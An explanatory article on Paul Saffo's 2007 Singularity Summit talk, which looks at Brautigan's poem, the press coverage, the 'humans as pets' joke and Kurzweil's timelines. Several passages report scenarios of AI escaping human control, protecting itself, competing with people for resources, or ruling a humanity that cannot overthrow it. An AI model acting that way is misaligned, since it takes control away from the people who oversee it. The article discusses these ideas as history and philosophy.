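# Paul Saffo's talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit

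## What was the 2007 Singularity Summit, and why was Paul Saffo there?

"Machines of Loving Grace: Anticipating Advanced AI" is a talk that the technology forecaster Paul Saffo gave in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a two-day conference in San Francisco about the future of artificial intelligence. The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines become smarter than humans and the future becomes very hard to predict. Many of the speakers were trying to build such machines, whereas Saffo studied how new technologies catch on or fail to, and advised clients on the implications.

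### The event and its backers

The Summit took place on the weekend of 8–9 September at the Palace of Fine Arts, with the theme "AI and the Future of Humanity". Its organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Palo Alto nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe and later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's archive of the talks, *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

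Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, chaired the 2007 event and sent out the invitation in August. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) asked the speakers what stands in the way of advanced AI, what good and harm it could do, how far off self-improving AI is, and how people should prepare for it. Emerson believed that people still had "temporary but powerful leverage" over the outcome, and that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues. The Summit was meant to widen that group, so Emerson kept the price low. A $50 ticket covered a reserved seat on both days, two lunches and a Saturday reception. Emerson wrote that a conference of this kind would normally cost hundreds of dollars.

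Thiel's backing helped keep the price low. He had co-founded PayPal, ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital and was Facebook's first investor. In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, a preview for the San Francisco Chronicle, Abate (2007) called Thiel a principal backer and reported that Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Nanotech Institute and a speaker at the Summit, had invited him to dinner with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The two got on, and Thiel began to give money. Thiel would not tell Abate how much, and Emerson would say only that it had been enough to raise the profile of the institute and its conference.

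Thiel also hosted the two days and gave a talk on financial markets and the Singularity. In the preview, Abate raised the question of why anyone should take AI seriously when its promoters had oversold it so far. Thiel answered that people had overcorrected and now underestimated it. Orban (2007), who was in the audience, recorded in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* that Thiel opened the proceedings on Saturday morning by saying the twenty-first century would be far greater than the twentieth, or far more terrible, or both.

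Attendance at the Summit is uncertain. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine Reason, put it at about 600. Abate, writing the day before the Summit, expected more than 700. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, gave a figure of about 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets. None of the three explained the number, though Bailey's looks like a reporter's estimate from the floor. Steve Omohundro spoke at the Summit and sat on the institute's advisory board, which gave him better access to the organisers but also some reason to round up. Emerson said the theatre had 962 seats, so Omohundro's figure amounts to a full house. Emerson had told Abate that the organisers would be "thrilled" to fill it. Even a full house would have been smaller than the previous year's crowd, when 1,300 people came to Stanford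 for a free event headlined by Kurzweil.

### Three meanings of the Singularity

Attendees did not agree on what the Singularity was. One wrote in a blog post, *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), that there seemed to be no settled definition, and no consensus on when a Singularity would come, whether it would do good or harm, or whether it would come at all. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, found that the AI people on the Saturday used the term to mean, roughly, the moment or period in which an artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence in some obvious and important way. People also disagreed about whether it would be a moment or a period. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who gave the opening keynote, argued for a period in which capable machines would spread gradually through a society that would itself be changing as they arrived.

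Yudkowsky spoke next and sorted discussion of the Singularity into three schools of thought, which he also set out in writing that month (Yudkowsky, 2007). In the written version, each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger claim that some of its followers add.

The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make a future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it did. The example also shows a limit of the strong claim, since a spectator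 who cannot predict the next move can still bet sensibly on who will win. Yudkowsky credited this school to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the Singularity its name. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge said that what follows the Singularity is as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

Accelerating change is the school of Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that people intuitively expect the future to bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, and that they are wrong because technology helps to make more technology, so the pace keeps rising. Moore's Law, for example, is the long-running tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Someone who watched the count go from one unit to two, and expected another unit every two years, would predict 11 units after twenty years, but ten doublings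 give 1,024. The school's strong claim is that such curves are smooth enough to extend into the future, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

This school met the most direct resistance at the Summit. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that many things do not accelerate. In Bailey's account of the argument, world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil, who took part by video link, answered that his projections were generally about information technology, and that output figures do not capture how much better the products have become. His example was that an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, while a new low-end iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. The reply is fair for computers, but it narrows the thesis,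 because a curve for computing power does not by itself show how fast everything else will follow. Corwin objected that it is easy to draw a line through developments that have already happened, much as it is easier to assemble a dinosaur's skeleton than it would have been to foresee the dinosaur.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose argument Vinge quotes in the essay *Technological Singularity*. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could then do the same again. Yudkowsky, who counted himself in this school, gave an example without robots. If people get brain implants that make them more intelligent, they will probably use the extra intelligence to design better implants.

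Such a loop explodes if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that this would happen. If the average were 0.9, a first improvement would lead to about ten in all, counting itself, and the process would die out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would produce about 117 improvements. Good's argument shows that a loop is possible, but not whether the average is above one. Speed also matters. Bailey reported that on stage Yudkowsky imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

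Yudkowsky told the audience that the schools support but don't depend on one another. In writing, he limited this to their core claims and said that their strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 is predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds have taken it over, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

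If the curves are smooth, a forecaster can predict AI largely by reading them correctly, but if Vinge is right, there is a date beyond which forecasting is pointless. Vinge drew this conclusion himself in February 2007, when he said that the Singularity "almost by definition" makes long-term thinking impractical. He was speaking in the Long Now Foundation's seminar series on long-term thinking, and Paul Saffo was on the foundation's board.

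### A forecaster among the builders

Saffo had built his reputation at the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit research and consulting firm that studies technological, economic and social change and its long-range consequences. An older biography, the Long Now Foundation's *Paul Saffo*, describes him as the institute's director, and Saffo's own *About Paul* lists Director and Roy Amara Fellow among his former positions. According to SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo on Forecasting Innovation in Silicon Valley* (2007), an account of a breakfast talk eleven days before the Summit, he was on sabbatical from the institute and teaching at Stanford. Emerson's list of speakers gave his affiliation as Stanford and called him a "leading technology forecaster". He had also recently published an article on the rules of effective forecasting in the July issue of the Harvard Business Review.

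Saffo insisted on the word "forecaster". McGee (2005), in *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting*, heard him distinguish it from "futurist". In Saffo's usage, a futurist argues for a particular future, while a forecaster observes, tries to mark out how uncertain things are, and frames the choices that might affect the result. At the 2007 breakfast he called himself a "professional bystander". Reason's *A Thought From the Singularity Summit* still introduced him as a futurist.

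By that definition, the Summit had many futurists. The institute wanted AI that was friendly to humans to come first, and several of the speakers ran companies that were trying to produce a general artificial intelligence. No source records why the organisers also wanted a bystander, but the questions they posed, about how far off self-improving AI is and how we should prepare, suggest a reason. An engineer may have strong views on both without having studied how earlier predictions of that sort turned out, and Saffo had spent his career on such predictions. He had also told McGee's conference in 2005 that he was paying more attention to robotics as potentially the next big thing.

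Saffo was not the only outsider. Emerson wanted the discussion to reach beyond a few scientists, and the programme included Thiel on finance, the sociologist James Hughes on public policy, Charles Harper of the John Templeton Foundation, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. Saffo's reputation drew at least one listener. The Long Now Foundation's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* describes how its writer came to hear what lay ahead as technological change accelerated, and instead heard Saffo read a poem by Richard Brautigan.

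Saffo shared a session with two men who worked on AI directly. According to a list of recordings copied by the blogger Galili, Neil Jacobstein spoke first, then Ben Goertzel, then Saffo, followed by a panel discussion among the three. Jacobstein was chief executive of Teknowledge and spoke about uses of early-stage AI. Goertzel was the institute's director of research and the founder of Novamente, a company that hoped to raise AI "babies" in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where human players would teach them. His talk was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

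No source states which of the two days Saffo spoke on. Orban's log of the Saturday morning does not include him, which leaves the Saturday afternoon and the Sunday. The order of the list of recordings does not settle the question, because it conflicts with the dates two speakers gave for their own talks. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, dated his talk to 9 September, and since he comes before Saffo on the list, Saffo would have spoken on the Sunday. But Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, dated his own talk to 8 September, and he comes well after Saffo. If the speakers appeared in the order of the list, one of those dates is wrong. The list may not be exact either, since it puts Wendell Wallach of Yale ahead of Sam Adams of IBM, whereas Orban, typing in the hall, heard Adams first.

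## What did Saffo argue in the talk?

Saffo argued that artists and writers were depicting the age of intelligent machines almost entirely as a disaster, and that a society with no other vision of the future would end up with one. He said poets and novelists should offer a better vision, and read the audience a poem as an example.

### The accounts of the talk

MIRI posted an 11-minute, 54-second recording of the talk on Vimeo. The journalist Dan Farber wrote about it for ZDNet in a post dated 9 September, "Singularity Summit 2007: Machines of loving grace". *Chiron and the Machines of Loving Grace* (Giordano, 2021), a philosopher's essay on poetry and AI, cites both. Other people transcribed the talks by Omohundro and Hughes, but no transcript of Saffo's has surfaced. This section takes the steps of his argument from the written accounts of Giordano and the Long Now Foundation rather than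 from the recording or Farber's post, so the wording is theirs and not Saffo's.

According to a Long Now writer who attended the talk, Saffo reminded the audience that artists and poets overwhelmingly portray the technological future as bad, and said that if people can imagine only an awful future, they will get one. He then read the one piece he could find that portrayed a world run by computers favorably, and he also posted its text on his own journal. The Long Now writer was sympathetic to Saffo, who sat on the foundation's board, but wrote the account within the month. The writer had also expected a forecast, which makes it less likely that they read this argument into the talk.

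Giordano, who presented a first version of the essay at a conference in November 2013, writes that Saffo worried about the tendency to be pessimistic about AI and thought the creativity of poets and novelists was the way to overcome it. This fits Long Now's description. Giordano also writes that Saffo hoped poetry could fill the gap between "Engineers", who want to solve the world's problems with more technology, and "Druids", who want to slow down and undo the damage of industrialisation. Those labels come from a piece Saffo wrote in 2013, so they are poor evidence of what the audience heard in 2007.

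Neither writer mentions the remark about humans as pets or any date for advanced AI, and neither describes the panel discussion with Jacobstein and Goertzel that followed.

### How dark were the pictures?

*Singular Mind Reading* (2007), a blog post published the Wednesday after the Summit and labelled "Scary Future", illustrates Saffo's complaint. Its writer had just heard of the Singularity Institute and was reminded of *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones in which two giant computers link up, become sentient and try to control the world.

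As a claim about all of fiction, though, Saffo's first step goes too far, because hopeful pictures were less scarce than Long Now's account suggests. Corwin began an account of the Summit by mentioning Data, the loyal and likeable android officer in *Star Trek*. Data serves under a human captain, so he does not quite meet Long Now's description of a world run by computers. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began to appear in 1987, do meet it, since benevolent machine minds run their rich and mostly peaceful civilisation. Saffo may not have known the novels, or he may have been looking only for something short enough to read aloud.

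The claim holds up better for poetry. In 1972 Robert Gangewere, who edited an anthology of writing about the American environment, observed that American poets seldom show technology and nature in harmony. He was introducing the poem that Saffo would read 35 years later.

### Brautigan's poem

The poem is Richard Brautigan's "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". Brautigan was a poet and novelist who became best known for *Trout Fishing in America*, though Long Now's writer guessed that he had programmed computers with punch cards. According to American Dust, an online archive of Brautigan's work, he spent ten days in January 1967 as poet-in-residence at the California Institute of Technology. In one poem from the visit, he complains of being bored on a rainy day, no matter how clever everybody there was.

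The Communication Company, a small San Francisco press, printed "All Watched Over" in 1967, first as a single sheet and then in a collection of the same name. It gave away all 1,500 copies of the collection, and Brautigan let anyone reprint the poems if they did not charge for them. Reason dated the poem to 1968, when several magazines reprinted it.

The poem has three scenes. In the first, animals and computers share a meadow and program one another, as peacefully as clean water meeting the sky. In the second, deer wander past computers in a forest of pines and electronics as if the machines were flowers. The last describes a whole ecology in which people no longer have to work, they have gone back to nature and to the other mammals, and machines look after everyone. Each scene opens with "I like to think", followed by an impatient aside in brackets. In the first two asides Brautigan asks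 for this future to come soon, and in the third he insists that "it has to be!"

Readers have never agreed on whether Brautigan meant the poem sincerely. Caroline Bokinsky, in a 1980 reference article that American Dust reproduces, read it as a vision of an ideal world where people and nature live in harmony. The poet Vijay Nambisan read it similarly in 2000, as picturing a world where neither humans nor computers try to dominate. Griffin (2025), in *An annotated reading of "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace"*, calls it techno-utopian, as Bailey did in the short post for Reason after hearing Saffo.

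Gangewere also wrote that if the reader detects irony, the poem joins the mainstream of American verse against technology. A participant in a university course wrote on its blog, English 738T (2012), about feeling a chill at the last line. The participant wondered whether the poem itself supported that response or whether it came from living in an age when electronic systems track people without asking them. Such a reader takes "watched over" to mean being under surveillance. A writer for the small press The Operating System found both a utopia and a dystopia in the poem.

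Giordano also hears doubt in the poem, because its bracketed asides sound to him like a man trying to convince himself. He supports this with Brautigan's novel *In Watermelon Sugar*, about a gentle community living beside the ruins of an industrial society. The community has killed off the talking tigers that used to eat some of its adults, and one character insists that it destroyed its own meaning by doing so. Giordano argues from this that Brautigan knew what people might lose in such harmony. The novel is suggestive evidence, but it can't establish the tone of a separate poem.

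If the poem is sincere, it was a real exception to Saffo's rule, though already 40 years old. Nambisan thought it was too childlike and innocent for anyone to write now, and that college friends once moved by Brautigan would now laugh at the choice. That supports Saffo's complaint about the culture, but it also means he was asking for something writers might find very hard to produce.

If the poem is ironic, it is one more dark picture and no longer Saffo's exception. That would strengthen the first step of his argument, but it would also mean he had offered a satire as the model for the third. Still, Saffo only needed the audience to come away with a hopeful picture, whether or not Brautigan was sincere. At least one listener did, since Bailey wrote, "Call me sappy, but I really liked the poem."

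### Can stories steer a technology?

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and neither Long Now nor Giordano reports any evidence that Saffo gave for it. As Long Now phrased it, the claim is that people who can imagine only an awful future will get one, which does not imply that people who imagine a good future will get that.

This matters for the most obvious counterexample, the 1960s. Charles Perry, a historian of San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district, wrote that the vision of a utopia in which robots do all the work was widespread there at the time. An essay in the Hungarian journal Liget (2024) connects Brautigan's poem with the hackers' hope that computers would break down hierarchies instead of serving central power, and concludes that technology did not develop as people in the 1960s had hoped. So a hopeful picture is not enough, though Saffo could accept that and still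 say that a society needs one.

A story might affect a machine built years later by influencing the engineers who build it. J. Storrs Hall, who spoke at the same Summit, started from the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. According to Bailey, Hall pointed out that the stories were about the rules being inadequate. Hall proposed giving AI something like a conscience instead. Brautigan's poem reached engineers too. In the 1970s the group behind Community Memory, a public computer bulletin board in a Berkeley record shop, called itself Loving Grace Cybernetics. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, named an essay on the benefits of AI "Machines of Loving Grace" after the poem, as the design studio Here Design notes in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Stories evidently give engineers problems to work on and names for their projects,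 but none of these cases shows that a machine turned out differently as a result.

The other route is through the public. Vinge had argued in February 2007 that people who have hope, information and the means to communicate soon behave more wisely. If he's right, a society that feels only dread about AI will probably handle it worse. But people would also need information and the means to communicate, which a poem doesn't provide.

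There are also reasons to doubt that stories have much influence. Two months before the Summit, the novelist Doctorow (2007), in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, described science fiction as a literature of the present, and gave the example of Orwell turning 1948 into *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If he is right, gloomy novels may reflect whatever is going wrong, and more cheerful ones would not fix it. Vinge later gave another reason. *the singularity will go mainstream* (2008), an account of the following year's conference, reports him saying that hundreds of thousands of people were bringing the Singularity closer by improving things in their own fields, such as the ways people interact with computers, and that most of them did not realise it. If so, most of them were not following anyone's picture of it.

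An example Peter Norvig used in his talk to show how forecasts go wrong suggests that technology can also exceed what a good writer imagines. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1986 novel *The Songs of Distant Earth*, people fleeing a doomed planet can store only a few billion pages of text. One person at a time can search them, and an answer takes tens of seconds. Twenty years later, Google held tens of billions of pages and was answering tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second. The example bears on Saffo's argument because Clarke's low expectations did not hold the engineers back, but those expectations were about storage and speed, while Saffo was concerned with what sort of society people would end up with.

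Imagining bad outcomes can also be useful. Omohundro described self-improving machines that would protect themselves and compete with humans for resources, and then proposed teaching them human values. He had to imagine the danger before he could suggest a way to avoid it. Saffo's second step is therefore most plausible as a claim about people who imagine only disaster, since they may know what to avoid but have no goal to work toward.

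Even then, writers may not be able to do what Saffo asked. Bailey reported that Vinge arrived at the idea of the Singularity partly because he found it hard to write about a future with minds greater than ours. According to Corwin, Brooks argued in his keynote that people who watched the first balloons over Paris had no grounds for speculating about aircraft noise, and that anyone who simply adds advanced AI to the present-day world will produce an equally dated scenario. This objection applies to hopeful scenarios as well as frightening ones.

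### Giordano's objection

Giordano objects to Saffo's assumption that AI will inevitably surpass human control. He writes that thinkers from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to Saffo and the philosopher David Chalmers have seen the dangers of AI but have accepted this outcome. He thinks their cautious optimism is tied to that acceptance. If machines will take over anyway, people can do little more than hope that the machines will be kind.

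Giordano's account of Saffo's view relies on a later essay, *What Will Be The Place Of Humans In A World…* (Saffo, 2015). In it, Saffo wrote that the biggest question is what place humans will have among a fast-growing population of autonomous machines, rather than whether superintelligences will eventually appear. This treats their arrival as a secondary matter, but a machine can be more intelligent than people without escaping their control. The essay is also less resigned than Giordano's summary suggests. Saffo said that a world with robust AI terrified him, but so did a world without it, because people had built a civilisation too complex and fast-moving for them to manage alone. He was therefore arguing that we need AI, which is a different claim from saying that we cannot stop it.

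The second step of the 2007 talk is also hard to reconcile with Giordano's charge, because if what people imagine helps decide what they get, the future is still at least partly open. Giordano's best evidence is the poem. Saffo could have chosen another hopeful future, but he read one in which machines are already in control and people are content to be in their care.

Saffo hoped poets would enrich people's sense of what AI could be, whereas Giordano wants them to make people pause and notice what they are losing. Giordano doubts that a kinder vision would change much, because people mostly program AI to serve political competition and an economic system that is destroying nature. He borrows an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who described governments using computers and game theory to choose their foreign policy. Officials enter what they take to be the rules of international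 politics and ask for the best next move. Bateson warned that if they follow the advice, they have endorsed those rules.

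## How did the press cover the talk, and where does the remark about pets come from?

Most of the surviving news stories about the Summit leave Saffo out. The exceptions are Farber's ZDNet post and Bailey's post for Reason, which has a single sentence about the poem. Bailey put the idea that lucky humans might become the machines' pets in a headline without crediting anyone. Saffo published his own version of the remark in 2009, and Life magazine had printed a nearly identical line in 1970. No known report from 2007 attributes the remark to Saffo.

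### What reporters chose to cover

The few stories that are still easy to find may not be typical of the more than 40 outlets that Omohundro counted. The Associated Press's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) was probably the most widely read, since other outlets reprint the agency's stories. The version that Fox News ran starts with black holes, then turns to self-programming computers and brain implants. It reports that Yudkowsky's greatest fear was that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving but amoral AI that turned hostile. It gives 2029 as Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but that is his date for human-level AI. It also gives critics a paragraph, including some who joked about a coming "nerdocalypse".

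The timing of Saffo's talk may explain why this story doesn't mention him. The reporter described futurists gathering on Saturday and quoted only Brooks and Yudkowsky, who gave the first two talks that morning. Saffo spoke later in the weekend, perhaps after the story was published.

The AP's quotation from Brooks, "We and our world won't be us anymore," sounds like a warning because it directly follows a sentence about researchers who wanted ethical guidelines. Corwin, who was in the audience, gave a calmer account, in which Brooks expected many people to have neural implants and other modifications by the time general AI arrived, changing both the machines they built and how they dealt with them. The AP included a second remark that hints at this, that "who is us and who is them" would become a different sort of question, but left out the reasoning.

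China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007), published in the newspaper's youth pages, kept only the first three paragraphs of the AP story. It left out Yudkowsky's fear and the critics, so the article had an alarming headline but mentioned nobody who was afraid.

The San Francisco Chronicle published its story the day before the Summit, so Abate could not report what anyone said on stage. He wrote mostly about Thiel and Emerson, and the speakers he highlighted were Brooks, Norvig, Jurvetson and Peterson. His opening is evidence for Saffo's complaint about artists, because it introduced AI to general readers through fiction. He wrote that people had long imagined robots that might cook your eggs or enslave your planet, and he asked whether the real ones would resemble Data from *Star Trek* or the killer machines in the film *I, Robot*. A chess news site reposted the start of the story and noted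 that Thiel was a chess master. A commenter there called the subject "scary stuff" and hoped that the first independent robot would wake up on the right side of the bed.

Bailey wrote a much fuller account in his column of 11 September. He began by asking whether a super-smart AI would keep humans as pets, turn the whole Earth, people included, into "computronium" (matter rearranged to do computing), or do something else. He then discussed how to build such a machine, what could go wrong and whether anyone should try. James Hughes, for instance, pointed to the Storm worm, a malicious program that had infected more than 50 million computers and launched attacks in response to attempts to stop it. Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., asked the audience to imagine AI working on ageing around the clock, doing the work of 100,000 scientists. Bailey concluded that everyone should hope the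 Singularity Institute would create friendly AI first.

Bailey therefore told his readers about benefits as well as dangers. He named at least ten speakers but not Saffo. He also left out Brooks, who gave the keynote, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought of Saffo's talk. He had devoted a post on Reason's site to the poem the day before, but did not explain there why Saffo read it. Readers of both pieces could learn that a speaker had referred to a poem and that AI might keep people as pets, but not that the speaker thought such images could affect what happened.

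### Tracing the pets remark

Bailey did not say who had raised the possibility of humans as pets. Brooks came close to it on the Saturday, though he compared humans to wild animals. According to Corwin, Brooks described a common doom scenario in which an AI emerges and thinks of humans as we might think of chipmunks. Corwin added that the best we could hope for then might be that the machines find us cute. Brooks was not predicting this scenario. He thought an AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as someone was to build a 747 in their back yard by accident, and he suggested that people might not be smart enough to build an AI on purpose.

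The earliest known version of the pets remark under Saffo's name dates from 2009, when the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. *Discovery (or Creation) of Non-Human Intelligence Cures Humankind’s Existential Loneliness* (Saffo, 2009) argues that this would be finding or building an intelligence at least equal to ours, because humans are a lonely species that badly wants someone else to talk to. Saffo expected robots so appealing that people would demand the right to marry them, but he feared they might become too clever to want to talk to us, or develop an agenda that made no sense to us. He wrote, "If we are lucky, our new mind children will treat us as pets," and added that if we are very unlucky, they will treat us as food.

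An essay from 2009 can't show what Saffo said in 2007. None of the AP, Chronicle and Reason pieces links him to the remark, nor does the Long Now Foundation's account of the talk. That leaves no outlet, date or exact wording for a 2007 version, and the coverage doesn't show whether he said it on stage, to a reporter or not at all. The recording of the talk could show whether he said it on stage.

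The joke was much older. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life, quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, on a computer that ran the nation's economy or nuclear defences and came to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky warned that people might never get control back and would survive at the machines' "sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Life also printed that sentence in large type. Saffo's version has the same structure, but he did not mention Minsky. The phrase "mind children" comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The part about food is not in Life and may be Saffo's own.

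The attribution of the line to Minsky depends on Darrach, who was not a reliable reporter. Muehlhauser (2016) collected complaints about the article while reviewing early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Darrach described following the robot Shakey down a corridor and watching it push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the Shakey project's leaders, said the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Raphael also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

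Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, but the denial historians describe in detail concerns another quotation. In it, he supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and he later said the quotation was "made up". None of the passages Muehlhauser cites mentions the pets line, and Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky may well have made the joke, but the evidence is one sentence in an article whose other quotations he disowned.

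Later writers have been less careful. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has Minsky saying, around 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", and gives no source. This changes the joke by making even life as a pet too much to hope for. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) quotes Darrach's wording correctly but presents it as Minsky's famous reply to a question about humanity's future with computers. Darrach reported no such question, and Sparrow does not mention the dispute over Darrach's article.

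### Why a lucky pet is still unfree

Anyone who makes the joke concedes that machines will have power over people and that people will be unable to take that power back. Survival then depends on the machines' goodwill, and the word "lucky" suggests that people will have no say in that either. The Singularity Institute wanted goodwill to be designed into the machines, not left to luck. Thiel told Abate before the Summit, "There is still time to affect this."

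Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster for human freedom. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that you are free only if nobody dominates you. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests. This is domination even if the stronger party never interferes. A dog with the run of the house roams only by permission, because its owner could lock it in tomorrow. If a superintelligence could overrule people whenever it liked, they would be in the dog's position, however well it treated them.

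Sparrow also expects this dependence to affect how people behave. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without needing to bow and scrape. Sparrow thinks people living under a superintelligence would fail it. They would pander to the machine much as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and would struggle to make plans because they worried about how it might react.

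One objection is that a friendly AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only because citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Most people who write about superintelligence assume it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, and if so, citizens could not overthrow it.

A better reply is that engineers might build a machine that could never want to overrule people. A human master is frightening in large part because the master may have a change of heart. If the machine's design forced it to follow people's interests and give way when they objected, its power would no longer be arbitrary in Pettit's sense. Sparrow's first answer is that such a machine could still harm people if it wanted to. That argument seems too broad, because a large enough majority of your neighbours could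 also enslave you if they all wanted to, and few people conclude from this that nobody is free.

Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican ideas about liberty "to their limits". He also accepts that people would still be free if the machine's design prevented it from acting against humanity's interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with fixed desires would count as a genuine agent. Fixed desires would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of our interests differed from our own. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about engineering. Sparrow's argument is much harder to answer when the machine merely happens to be kind, as in the joke.

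Some people like the idea of being a pet. In IT Pro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, the Apple co-founder says that we want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of us all the time. Wozniak had started feeding his own dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat it as he would like to be treated. He expected the machines to be kind because they would be clever enough to realise they needed us, though he did not say why they would. Sparrow allows that people might have reason to accept such a life in some circumstances, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat.

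Sparrow also suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook domination partly because their funders already hold so much power over other people. One of his examples is Thiel, whose foundation helped fund the institute behind the Summit. This might explain why the subject gets little attention, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

### The joke and the hopeful talk

If Saffo did make the joke at the Summit, it went against his call for hopeful visions, since its only outcomes are captivity and being eaten, unless he meant it as an example of the gloom he was criticising. It serves a different purpose in the 2009 essay, where it ends a paragraph about what he feared.

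The joke is closer to the poem Saffo read. A contented pet would fit Brautigan's last scene, but in the first scene the programming goes both ways, and pets do not program their owners. Sparrow thinks this two-way influence is much of what a pet lacks.

In later essays, Saffo gave machines roles other than that of owner. In the 2015 essay, he wrote that people needed "allies and agents". In an essay about life in 2035, Saffo (2025) expected synthetic minds to vastly outnumber people. He imagined some people worshipping AI and others relying on guardian AIs to protect them from hostile ones. The pets in that essay are cats, which grow closer to the AI-enabled vacuum cleaner than to the people they live with, and dogs, which still prefer humans.

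## How did Saffo's view of timing differ from Kurzweil's?

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. No known account of Saffo's talk gives a date for either or identifies which developments he expected first. Both men thought that people overestimate what technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term, but they differed over whether anyone can predict a particular year from the curve of technological progress.

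### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil explained both dates in *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website about the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that reproducing the brain's abilities would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he said information technology doubles in power every year. He therefore expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010, and $1,000 worth of computing to match it by 2020. The software would come from studying the brain. Brain scanners were also doubling in resolution every year, and Kurzweil expected working models of every brain region by the late 2020s. By 2029, engineers could run those models on $1,000 machines a thousand times more powerful than a brain.

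According to Bailey, Kurzweil predicted at the Summit that within 15 years (by 2022) a $1,000 laptop would have enough power to simulate the brain, and that AIs would exist before 2030. The laptop prediction was close to one he had made in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). There he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2023. He added that such hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI.

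Kurzweil chose 2045 for the Singularity because he thought non-biological intelligence would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence by then. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would spend a billion times that amount, a trillion dollars, on computing each year, which would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so the same yearly spending would buy a billion times the human total.

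Yearly doubling would be too slow for this. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, so computing power would have to double every five or six months to get there in the 12 to 15 years available. Kurzweil could assume such a pace because he believed the doubling time was shrinking. In the 2001 essay, he put it at three years in the early twentieth century, two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and one year by the time he was writing. The 2045 date depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink, which is a bolder assumption than Moore's Law.

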